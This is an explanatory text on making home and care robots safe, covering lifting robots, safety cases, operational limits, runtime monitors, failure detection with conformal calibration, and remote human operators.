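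Near misses become useful when the engineer can measure separately how often a slip turns into a drop. If a test rig makes the grip slip 3,000 times with a dummy and the robot recovers every time, at most 0.1% of slips end in a drop, and the bound on the drop rate falls to one in 100,000. This assumes that slips on the rig resemble those in bedrooms. Near misses also give an early warning, because if slips double after an update, the maker will notice long before it could detect a doubling of drops. But some accidents have no familiar near miss. Engineers could hardly have predicted from Cruise cars' close calls with pedestrians that one would pull over with a woman underneath it.

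### Safety cases

Since no one kind of evidence is enough, engineers in several industries combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim that someone could prove false, such as "this robot drops fewer than one resident in 10,000 lifts, in care homes with this model of bed". The maker divides that into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the lifting robot, it might have to show that

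- the robot completed 30,000 lifts of a dummy without a drop;
- the test equipment would have recorded any drop;
- residents move in ways that the dummy reproduced;
- the robots in use run the version that passed;
- staff will not use the robot with other beds.

Writing the argument out this way lets a regulator see its weak points. The third claim about residents is probably the most open to challenge, even after 30,000 clean lifts. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle such an assumption by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a particular lift involves a movement the dummy never made, the maker then can't claim a drop rate below one in 1,000, no matter how many more lifts it tests with dummies.

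Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that engineers making safety cases usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. In their view, even a proper calculation raises confidence only modestly above what the separate pieces of evidence support. A good development process and a long test without failures justify more confidence together than either does alone, but not enough to claim a failure probability several orders of magnitude lower.

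The main alternative to asking for a failure probability is to require good engineering practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Some experienced engineers go further and reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think estimating them wastes effort and tempts people to fool themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about probability. They are right about that, but the critics' worry about invented numbers is fair when a maker has tested in only 30 homes.

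Kalra and Paddock suggest limited pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Another option is to design the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on a failure rate too low to prove. Under 1991 draft guidance for British nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

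## Limiting the task and making failures harmless

A maker that can't prove a very low failure rate can change the job so that a higher one is acceptable. The maker can keep the machine out of conditions where it tends to fail, or arrange the work so that a failure does little harm. The fence around a welding arm does both, because it stops people from disturbing the parts and from standing where the arm could hit them.

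### The robot vacuum

Robot vacuums often miss corners, jam on socks and run out of battery under the sofa. People buy them anyway because these failures do little harm. The vacuum may reach the missed corner the next day, and a stuck one stays where it is until somebody pulls it out. If a failed run does half as much harm as a successful run does good, the formula for the lifting robot, *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*), means the vacuum is worth using if it succeeds more than 33% of the time.

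A robot vacuum's failures do little harm because of how makers designed it. It has no arms, so it can't drop anything. It weighs a few kilograms, moves more slowly than a person walks, and backs off when its bumper touches something. It has sensors underneath to detect the top of the stairs. Its task is also narrow because it cleans only flat floors, and its owner cleans the shelves and stairs.

It still has one memorable failure. If the dog has had an accident on the carpet, the vacuum may drive through it and spread it around the house. Nothing has touched the bumper and there is no edge, so the vacuum's basic checks find nothing wrong. (Some newer models use a camera to look for pet mess.)

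### Operational design domains

An *operational design domain* is the written list of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from driverless cars, where the list covers such things as road types, speeds and weather. Waymo shortened its list when it kept its cars off faster roads at times of likely flooding. For a robot that lifts care-home residents, the list might be:

- one model of bed, with its wheels locked;
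- a dry, level floor with two metres of clear space;
- residents who weigh between 45 and 90 kg and have no recent fractures;
- a carer on the same corridor.

The mixture formula shows how much such a list can reduce failures. Suppose 10% of the situations the robot would meet without the list are unfamiliar, and it fails in 40% of those and in 0.1% of familiar ones. In 1,000 lifts, it fails about 41 times. If the list excludes nine in ten of the unfamiliar situations, the robot turns down 90 lifts and fails in about five of the other 910. If the list excluded all of them, the robot would fail about once in the other 900 lifts. Narrowing the list further would not help, because the remaining failures happen in familiar conditions.

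Somebody still has to do the 90 lifts that the robot does not attempt. This may not be a serious problem in a care home, but a man who bought the robot because he lives alone would have to stay in his chair.

The list is also useful only if someone can check its conditions. A robot can weigh the resident and measure the slope of the floor, and a member of staff can look up recent fractures in the medical notes. But nobody can check beforehand that a resident won't suddenly grab the bed rail, so adding that condition would protect the maker in court more than the resident. Conditions can also change during a job. Waymo's cars were on freeways they had permission to use when they came to the closed lanes. If the lights go out while a robot is holding someone in the air, the robot is outside its listed conditions and can no longer decline the job.

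A short list does make testing easier. A maker that sells only to care homes with identical rooms can do most of its testing in a few of those rooms and concentrate on how the residents differ, instead of testing in thousands of different homes.

### Machines that lift people

The carer makes every decision when using a powered hoist. They fit the sling, check the straps and hold down the button that runs the motor. The hoist needs no cameras and has no control policy that could fail in an unfamiliar room. If the motor stops, the person stays in the sling, and with most hoists the carer can lower the person by hand. Blue Ocean Robotics markets a more elaborate hoist, the PTR Robot, which fits through a doorway and then widens to span a bed and a wheelchair. The carer still sets its height and width.

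The Japanese research institute RIKEN and a rubber manufacturer tried to build robots that lift people in two arms, as a carer does. They announced RIBA in 2009 and RIBA-II two years later. RIBA-II had rubber touch sensors on its arms and chest, which let a carer guide it by touch and let it sense the person's weight. RIKEN (2011) planned to test it in partner nursing homes, and the manufacturer hoped to sell such robots soon. A lighter successor, ROBEAR, followed in February 2015 and extended its legs during a lift to avoid tipping over. RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) acknowledged that no care facility was using robots to lift people. The research centre closed five weeks later, and the project at RIKEN ended with it.

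RIKEN's announcement of ROBEAR claimed that the robot's sensors let it lift patients without endangering them, but gave no count of lifts or failures. It also didn't explain what the arms would do if the power failed while they were holding a patient. According to RIKEN, carers lift patients from bed to wheelchair about 40 times a day. At that pace, a robot that failed once in 1,000 lifts would fail about every 25 days.

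Hug, a smaller Japanese machine made by Fuji, does less. A seated person leans forward onto a padded support, and the machine raises them just far enough to move them to a bed or toilet. Because the person stays low and supported, a stop halfway should be uncomfortable more often than dangerous. James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months at a care home in Japan that tried Hug and two other robots. He told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that more than 80% of the home's care workers reported back pain, so everyone expected them to welcome Hug. They rejected it, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". Wright also found that robots created extra work because staff had to move, clean and store them.

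Wright's account gives no sign that Hug dropped anyone. A lifting robot can be safe enough and still fail because the people meant to use it think it makes their work worse. The same care home later adopted robot vacuums, which did a job the staff were glad to give up.

Shigeki Sugano's laboratory at Waseda University in Tokyo is developing AIREC, a robot meant to do more without a person in control. The laboratory's *Is Coexistence Between Humans and Robots Possible?* describes it as a general-purpose machine for chores, customer service and care, with goals set for 2050. AIREC can help a person sit up or put on socks, but Sugano does not yet consider it ready for care facilities, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (2025).

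One of the robot's tasks is to turn a patient from their back onto their side. Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues used two cameras, one with a very wide view and one that measures depth, to work out the patient's posture from close up. Their software built a mathematical model of the body from these measurements and used it to plan the path of the robot's arms. Turning someone in bed is a sensible task to start with because the mattress carries most of the weight. If the arms stop halfway, the patient will usually roll back or stay put.

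The American company ReviMo gives control to the person being lifted. Its robotic wheelchair lift, Niko, moves people between bed, chair and toilet or helps them stand, according to AgeTech Collaborative's *Uplifting Robots for Independent Living* (2026). The user steers it to the bedside and operates the lift with a wireless controller. A user who feels a strap pinching can therefore stop the lift at once, without relying on a camera to detect the problem. If the machine gets stuck while the user is alone, they can press an alarm button, but someone has to be near enough to respond. A person with advanced dementia could not safely operate the controller. ReviMo is taking names for a waiting list. Its evidence includes a warm testimonial from a user whose condition limits the strength of his arms and legs, but a testimonial can't show how often a lift goes wrong.

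Many care homes in Japan use robots. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes research on about 860 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, and lists lifting aids among the three main types of robot in them. Carers wear some of these aids and still hold the resident with their own arms. By 2022, almost three-quarters of Japanese nursing homes used at least one of these three types, according to Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?*. Monitors, which have no arms, were the most popular. They include bed pads that alert staff when a resident is about to fall out of bed.

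### Force limits and soft arms

Factories also use collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence. These robots have to avoid touching anyone, and limit their force in case they do. A robot that lifts people can't work this way, because it has to hold them and support their weight. A 70 kg man weighs about 690 newtons, nearly five times the 140-newton limit that a simulated robot exceeded when its finger pressed a stove button. Helping an elderly person out of bed is beyond the present standard for collaborative robots, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

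The maker of a lifting robot can limit pressure instead. If the man's weight rests on 600 square centimetres of padded arm, the pressure is a little over one newton per square centimetre. If it rests on 20 square centimetres along a hard edge, the pressure is 30 times as high, which is dangerous for old and fragile skin. Slings spread the load well, which is one reason hoists still use them.

ROBEAR's designers also used motors with a very low gear ratio so that its joints would give way when someone pushed against them. To move a robot's arm by pushing on it, a person has to turn the motor inside the joint, and gears make that harder. The motor's resistance to a change in speed, as felt at the arm, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000, while a ratio of 10 multiplies it by only 100. An arm with low gearing therefore gives way more easily if it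 bumps into a patient's ribs.

A robot with lower gearing needs a stronger motor to lift the same person. A joint that yields to a push also yields to the patient's weight when the motor loses power, so it needs a brake that clamps by itself when the current stops. Many hoists use a screw that the load can't turn backwards, so they hold the person up without power, but they don't give way if they squash someone's foot.

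Another option is to build the whole machine from soft material. Stanford's *Researchers prepare robots for an aging society* describes Allison Okamura's inflatable "vine robots", plastic tubes that lengthen as they fill with air. They can slide under a heavy, fragile object with very little friction, and Okamura and colleagues at MIT have shown that the tubes can curl under a person and lift them out of bed. A slow puncture would presumably lower the person gently, though a burst might not. Okamura calls herself "a little anti-humanoid" and prefers a separate machine for each job.

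Designers can also change who does the risky part of a task. The drinking robot that pushed a user backwards had to bring a cup all the way to a person's mouth. Stretch, a wheeled robot with one telescoping arm that costs nearly $30,000, holds out a bottle and lets the person drink through a straw, as O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, reports. If the bottle is five centimetres out of place, the person can lean over to reach it. (This is no help to someone who can't move their head.)

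### A monitor between the policy and the motors

Engineers can also check each movement before the robot makes it. In *runtime assurance*, a simple and well-tested program supervises a complicated one while it runs. When a lifting robot reaches for a man in a chair, the process might go like this:

1. The learned policy proposes a movement for the next twentieth of a second.
2. A monitor uses a simple model of the arm to predict the result, and compares the force, the speed and the distance from the man's head with fixed limits.
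3. If the movement is within the limits, the monitor passes it on to the motors.
4. If not, a backup controller takes over. It might slow the arm along its present path until it stops.
5. The policy regains control once the arm is well within the limits again.

Some designs, called safety filters, replace the proposed movement with the nearest permitted one instead of switching to a backup.

With a monitor, nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. Its maker can retrain it every month without restarting the monitor's count of clean trials, as long as the monitor and the robot stay the same. The monitor is also much easier to test, because engineers can feed it dangerous commands on purpose instead of waiting years for the policy to do something dangerous. If it blocks 300 out of 300, then by the rule of three it misses fewer than about 1% of commands of that kind.

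To be of any use, the monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent harm. An arm that is one centimetre from the man's head hasn't hit him, but if it needs ten centimetres to stop, it will. Engineers can build in the necessary caution with a *control barrier function*. They define a safety margin *h*, such as the distance between the arm and the man's head minus 20 cm. This margin is zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The monitor then allows only movements that satisfy

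d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. With *α* at 2 per second, a margin of 30 cm may shrink by at most 60 cm a second, a margin of 10 cm by at most 20 cm a second, and a margin of 1 cm by at most 2 cm a second. At zero it may not shrink at all. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches the limit, and as long as it obeys the condition, it never crosses it. (A heavy arm can't change speed instantly, so a real margin also has to allow for stopping distance.)

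The robot may not always be able to satisfy the condition. Suppose the margin is 30 cm and the man lurches towards the arm at 100 cm a second. The condition allows the margin to shrink by at most 60 cm a second, so the arm has to retreat at 40 cm a second or more. If a wall blocks its retreat, no movement satisfies the condition.

A monitor is also limited by the information it receives. If the policy proposes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 lifts and the monitor catches 99% of these, the robot makes a dangerous movement about once in 100,000 lifts. But if a tenth of the dangerous proposals are caused by a dirty camera that the monitor also uses, the monitor will probably miss all of those, and the rate rises to about one in 9,000. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as a force gauge in the wrist, may therefore improve safety more than making the monitor cleverer.

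### Stopping in mid-lift

In the example, the backup controller stops the arm, which is fine while the man is still in his chair. Once the robot's arms are holding his weight, stopping would leave him hanging and letting go would drop him, so the backup has to lower him onto something. To do that, it has to detect where the chair is now and how he is lying. The robot was given a learned policy largely to work this out, and a backup that can do the same is no longer a simple program that engineers can easily verify.

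Makers can reduce the problem by changing the lift to make the robot more like a hoist. If the robot raises the man only a few centimetres above the bed and slides him across, he nearly always has something underneath him. If he is in a sling with a brake that holds without power, the backup can hold him there until a carer comes.

Even when stopping is the right response, how the robot stops depends on its load. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, cite an experiment in which a robot arm carried water. When its controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, the water tilted by 22 degrees and some of it spilled. When the controller allowed for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds, and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. A person walking towards the arm at a normal pace would cover about 20 cm in the extra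 0.14 seconds. If the drink is hot, a monitor set up for an empty cup will therefore act too late to stop gently. (Moving can be the wrong response too, as it was when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.)

Failures are harder to make harmless in humanoid robots, because most of them balance on two legs and need power to stay upright. According to Prather and Keller, the average current model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all have hard metal, carbon-fibre or plastic shells. If a 66 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 75 cm, the fall releases nearly 500 joules. A 4 kg robot vacuum moving at 30 cm a second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. An emergency stop button makes most factory robots safer, but it could cause a humanoid to fall on someone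 by cutting its power.

When a balancing robot fails, the best it can do is lower itself in a controlled way. At a trade show in Taipei in 2026, a humanoid carried a tray to a presenter on stage and then collapsed at his feet. Qualcomm, which made the robot's main chip but not the robot, told TechRadar (*This hilarious robot collapse reminds me that robot development is nowhere near*) that a communication glitch had triggered a designed "safe-collapse", in which the robot lowered itself to its knees. By this account the safety system worked, but the robot was on an open stage and had already handed over the tray. A robot that lowered itself to its knees while helping somebody out of bed could pull them down with it.

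A wheeled base avoids much of this if it is wide and heavy enough for the load. It can't climb stairs, but that hardly matters for a robot that works in one bedroom.

### Hazards missing from the monitor

A monitor that checks force, speed and distance can't prevent an accident in which all three stay within their limits. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has snagged on a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm stays well away from the pitcher and every check passes, but the cord pulls the pitcher onto the floor. The robot vacuum that spreads dog mess fails in a similar way, because the mess doesn't trigger its bumper.

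The missing fact may be something the robot can't see. A hot glass looks much like a cold one, so a robot without a temperature sensor can burn somebody by handing them a glass, even if it stays within all its limits. The missing fact may also concern something that happened earlier. If a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth, the folded cloth may look clean when the next job is to wipe a pale chair. A log entry showing that the robot started cleaning the cloth doesn't prove that the paint is gone.

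Researchers have begun to give monitors a wider range of rules. Tsai and colleagues describe a system that made a robot arm move differently with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, and stopped it from putting a metal cup in a microwave. Another system, CORE, infers safety rules from camera images and marks the areas where a robot must not go. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce the boundary.

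This result suggests that a monitor becomes harder to trust as it covers more hazards. A monitor with three limits is simple enough for engineers to trust because it checks for very few. A large neural network can write rules that cover hazards such as cords and microwaves, but those rules may be wrong for the same reasons that the policy is wrong. The fixed limits on force and speed are worth keeping underneath those rules, since they still hold when the network interprets the room incorrectly.

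Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot treat an unresolved question as unknown rather than safe. If it can't see where a lamp's cord goes, it should look from another side, ask, or leave the lamp alone. A restriction such as "don't reuse this cloth" should stay in force across tasks until the robot has evidence that the cloth is clean. A robot that applied this rule too strictly would be useless, because a home is full of things a robot can't be sure about. They therefore want tests to distinguish *safe non-completion*, in which the robot fails at the task but hurts nobody, from both harmful failures and needless refusals. For example, a robot that sets a hot drink down on a nearby table has failed to deliver it, but that is much better than scalding someone.

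Better understanding will certainly help as robots become more capable, and one could argue that it will be enough, since a robot that understands kitchens will also understand cords. Tsai and colleagues reply that safety matters most at the limit of a robot's ability, when it can't do what somebody asked and is already holding something. That seems right, and it applies to the case of the grandfather more than to that of the lamp. However, their paper offers an argument and no new experiments, and nobody has yet shown that a robot built this way would do less damage in real homes.

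The proposal also assumes that the policy cannot bypass the monitor and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. The second assumption may not hold when a robot is halfway through a bad lift.

### Standards for robots that touch people or balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for robots in homes and care, ISO 13482. The current version, from 2014, covers personal-care robots. A new edition will cover service robots more broadly. ISO registered the final draft of the new edition in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

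The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment has sections on several of the problems described above, including power failure, instability while carrying loads, physical contact with people, and robots' autonomous decisions. For most hazards, it lists requirements for safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users, and finally checks that the measures work. A padded arm or a low lift is part of the design, a monitor is a safeguard, and a label telling people to stand clear is information.

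But that draft contained no requirements for transporting people with service robots. ISO (2025) also excludes "lifting or transporting people" from ISO 10218-1, its standard for industrial robots. Powered hoists come under the rules for medical devices, which the new edition of ISO 13482 is not intended to cover. A company that sells a robot only for lifting patients therefore knows roughly which rules apply, but the rules that should apply to a general-purpose home robot that folds laundry and also helps its owner out of bed are much less clear.

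Safety standards also have a gap for robots that have to balance. In its case for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, explained that ISO's rules for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, while its rules for driverless trucks exclude machines that need active control to stay upright. ISO is now writing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which covers both legged and wheeled machines. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, the work began in July 2025 and should take three years. In June 2026, ISO had a committee draft under review.

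This standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, the draft refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. Prather and Keller argue that most existing robot standards assume a machine that stays upright by itself, and that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone uses them around untrained people.

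## Detecting trouble and handing over to a person

A monitor that enforces limits on force and speed can stop a dangerous movement, but many failures stay within those limits. A robot may push gently at a jammed drawer for ten minutes, or put clean plates in the dishwasher. It has to detect that the task is going wrong before it can stop, try something else or call a person. This is difficult because a policy outputs a movement in every situation, including those unlike anything in its training.

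### Four signs of trouble

One sign of trouble is disagreement among copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. The copies propose similar movements in familiar situations but may differ in unfamiliar ones, as the copies of the image classifier did on pixelated photographs. However, they may also disagree when more than one movement would work, such as reaching round a cup on the left or the right.

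In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied policies that start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps until they form a movement. Their method compares the adjustments that different copies of a policy would make from the same intermediate point, so two equally good routes are less likely to count as disagreement. They report that it detects failures with an overall accuracy eight percentage points higher than existing methods.

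A robot can also measure how much its camera images differ from its training data. In *random network distillation*, engineers train a network to reproduce the outputs of another network, which has fixed random values, on familiar images. The trained network is less accurate on unfamiliar images, so the gap between the two outputs measures unfamiliarity. But a robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. Agia tested three detectors on simulated robots closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The detectors compared images with those from earlier successful runs. The robots succeeded in 41% of the runs, and the detectors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

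Inconsistent plans are another sign of trouble. Many policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Agia's method samples many possible plans each time, measures how much they differ from the previous set where the two overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. The total is high if a robot keeps switching between left and right, but not if it consistently plans to put a cup in the wrong place. In simulated tests, the method caught only 44% of such consistent failures.

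A vision-language model can detect failures by monitoring the robot for lack of progress. Agia gave GPT-4o the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and asked it to judge whether the robot was failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to respond to a falling glass but acceptable for a stalled robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* similarly proposes checking after each step whether the movement finished, whether it had the intended physical effect, and whether the result is what the user wanted.

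### How many failures the monitors catch

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors on the same 320 failed and 80 successful runs of surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle. The paper's own monitor uses a *world model*, a network that learns from successful demonstrations what the camera should see shortly after a given movement. The monitor raises an alarm when the real image is too unlikely given the world model's prediction. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when both the images are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are widely scattered.

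| Task | What the monitor looked for | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical tasks | Disagreement among three policies | 32% | 2.5% |
| Surgical tasks | Unfamiliar images | 62% | 2.5% |
| Surgical tasks | Lack of progress, judged by a vision-language model | 18% | 16% |
| Surgical tasks | Images that don't fit the movement | 96% | 2.5% |
| Pushing a chair | Inconsistent plans | 80% | 10% |
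| Pushing a chair | Lack of progress, judged by GPT-4o | 90% | 0% |
| Pushing a chair | Either of these two | 100% | 10% |
| Average of five tasks | Unfamiliar images and scattered movements | 91% | 35% |

The chair results come from 2024 experiments in Agia's thesis and rest on only ten failures and ten successes. Catching all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. A vision-language model did much worse on the surgical tasks, but the model was small, and a slipping needle is harder to see than a chair heading the wrong way. Neither study tested the models of late 2026.

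The world-model monitor has the best evidence behind it, but its 96% detection rate probably overstates its reliability. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by making the gripper open. The monitor caught 99% of those but only 88% of the failures that happened naturally. It also caught only 46% of failures when it used a fixed camera instead of the one on the robot's wrist.

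Every monitor has to trade missed failures against false alarms. With a strict alarm level, Römer and colleagues' combined monitor caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs. The table gives its results at a looser level. When either sign alone could trigger the alarm at that looser level, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

An alarm may come too late to be useful. Huang and colleagues' monitor raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, but a glass that slides off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. That monitor can stop a robot from treading on the broken glass, but saving the glass requires a warning before it slips.

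### Setting the alarm level

All these monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the robot stops. *Conformal calibration* sets that level from a collection of successful runs and gives a bound on the rate of false alarms. It works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, *α*.
2. Collect *n* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
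3. Record the highest score that the monitor reached in each run.
4. Sort these *n* peak scores from smallest to largest.
5. Compute *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number.
6. Set the alarm level at the *k*-th smallest score, and stop the robot whenever the score goes above it.

With 100 runs and a 5% target, *k* is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96. The alarm level is therefore the 96th smallest score, and four calibration runs went above it.

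This works because, if a new successful run comes from the same mix of conditions as the original 100, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The run triggers an alarm only if its score lands in the top five places, and the chance of that is 5/101, or 4.95%. This holds regardless of what the score measures or how its values are distributed.

Without the extra 1 in the formula, an engineer would set the alarm level at the 95th smallest score. That would leave six places above it where a new score could fall, so the chance of a false alarm would be 6/101, or 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

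The method needs few runs. With 19, *k* is 19, so the alarm level is the highest score seen and the chance of a false alarm is one in 20. Huang and colleagues calibrated each task this way. With fewer than 19 runs, no 5% bound is possible, so the ten runs Agia used for the chair can't support a bound below 1/11, or about 9%.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. About 1 in 20 sets of 100 runs would put the alarm level so low that the alarm went off in 9% or more of later successful runs.

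More importantly, the bound covers false alarms but not missed failures, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. Agia notes that guaranteeing to catch failures would require failed runs for calibration. For a robot that lifts people, researchers could collect those only with dummies, and even then the runs would not include every way the robot can fail.

### Calibration in one home and use in another

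The argument about the 101 places requires *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the odds. An unfamiliar home can easily break this condition. Suppose dim light raises every score, so that a run that would have ranked 60th in the laboratory now reaches the alarm level. The robot would then stop in about 40% of its successful runs. The robot could also fail without triggering the alarm if something in the new home kept the scores low.

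*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) says that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave can invalidate the bound, so it may stop holding even if the robot stays in the same room.

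It is hard to predict how much a change in conditions will weaken a conformal guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain forecasting tasks disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the guarantee held fell by less than one percentage point in some tasks and by more than 70 in others. Standard measures of how much the data had changed did not predict which tasks would have large drops.

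Robot tests show the same weakness. Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their strict alarm flagged 16% of successful runs. Some of those runs were in deliberately changed conditions. The team also used the same runs to train and calibrate part of the monitor, so the changed conditions may not fully explain the excess.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested an existing monitor on a real robot arm after changing the objects, lighting and clutter. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. On runs of the π0 policy, the monitor scored 0.41. An alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Adding runs with clutter, altered objects and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration raised its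 score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. With another policy, the same additions raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77. Varied data therefore help monitors as they help policies, but a maker still has to guess which changes a robot will meet in a new home.

Another remedy is to calibrate the monitor in the home itself. A robot that clears the table once a day could collect 19 successful runs in about three weeks. Somebody would have to watch the robot during those weeks, and the bound would no longer hold if the family redecorated.

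### A robot that asks which bowl

A robot can also use conformal calibration to decide when to ask a question. The best-known example is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google published in 2023. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability, perhaps 55% for the plastic bowl and 35% for the metal one.

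Beforehand, the engineers collect example instructions for which they know the right action. The score for each example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. The engineers sort these scores and pick the *k*-th smallest, as before. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 20%. When only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Here both bowls remain, so it asks a person to choose.

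The bound is more useful than the one on false alarms because it limits mistakes. With a 5% target, the actions the robot keeps include the right one at least 95% of the time. If the person always answers correctly, the robot ends up with the right action at least that often. For a plan with several steps, Ren and colleagues apply the bound to the whole sequence. A model with poor information gives several actions similar probabilities, so the robot asks more questions.

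The guarantee still assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration examples. It also covers only the choice of action, so a robot could choose the plastic bowl and then drop it. Three years later, Römer and colleagues wrote that in unfamiliar situations, general-purpose robot policies tend to make erratic movements confidently when they should stop or ask for help.

### Booked experts and calls from the road

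A robot that asks for help needs a person available to provide it. When 1X opened orders for its $20,000 home robot NEO in October 2025, buyers could book experts employed by the company for chores the robot didn't know. An expert wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO that month found that a person controlled everything it did in front of her, and that it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

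Remote staff for robotaxis usually do less, because the car keeps driving itself and they only respond to its requests or suggest a route. The car can request help at any moment, while a NEO owner books an appointment. A booked expert can help with a chore that the owner expects to be difficult, but not if the robot gets stuck holding a vase three hours before the appointment.

Delay also causes fewer problems when a remote worker gives advice than when the worker controls the machine directly. If the video arrives half a second late, a worker can still tell a stationary car which lane to take, but a worker steering a gripper toward a moving cup will close it where the cup used to be. But advice can be wrong, as when a remote worker told a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading passengers.

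### How many robots one person can cover

Suppose each robot needs help *λ* times per hour of work, and each call takes *m* minutes. One robot then uses *λm* minutes of an operator's hour. If the operator is to be busy for a share *u* of the time, the number of robots that one person can cover is

*N* = 60*u* / (*λm*).

With five minutes per call, this gives:

| How often each robot needs help | Robots per operator, always busy | Robots per operator, busy half the time |
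|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| Every hour | 12 | 6 |
| Every 10 hours | 120 | 60 |
| Every 100 hours | 1,200 | 600 |

An operator who does a whole chore by remote control can run only one robot at a time, so the maker pays for an hour of the operator's work for every hour of chores. A low price makes business sense only if most chores soon need no operator.

In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive said that its robotaxis received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and the company said it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Those figures imply that an assistant was busy for 30% to 80% of a shift.

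Operators need some idle time, because calls arrive at random and form queues. In a standard queueing model with five-minute calls, a robot waits five minutes on average for an operator who is busy half the time, and 20 minutes for one who is busy 80% of the time. If ten operators share the calls from ten times as many robots and are each busy half the time, only about 4% of calls have to wait.

This calculation assumes the calls are independent. If ten operators cover 600 robots and a faulty update makes all the robots call at once, the last one waits nearly five hours. Waymo had a milder version of this problem when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

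False alarms take up operators' time too. The table-clearing robot described at the beginning needs a person on nine evenings in 100 and takes 15 minutes per table, which comes to 0.36 calls per hour of work. An operator who was always busy could cover 33 such robots. If a monitor also flagged 2.5% of the runs that needed no help, and each false alarm took as long as a real call, the number would fall to 26. If it flagged 35% of those runs, the operator could cover only seven.

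### Delay and privacy

Remote help arrives seconds or minutes after a robot asks for it. Cruise's remote staff connected when the car was already dragging the woman underneath it. A remote operator can free a stuck robot or decide which of two bowls to use, but can't respond in time to catch a falling person. So the robot has to reach a safe state by itself before it calls for help, which is hardest while it is lifting someone.

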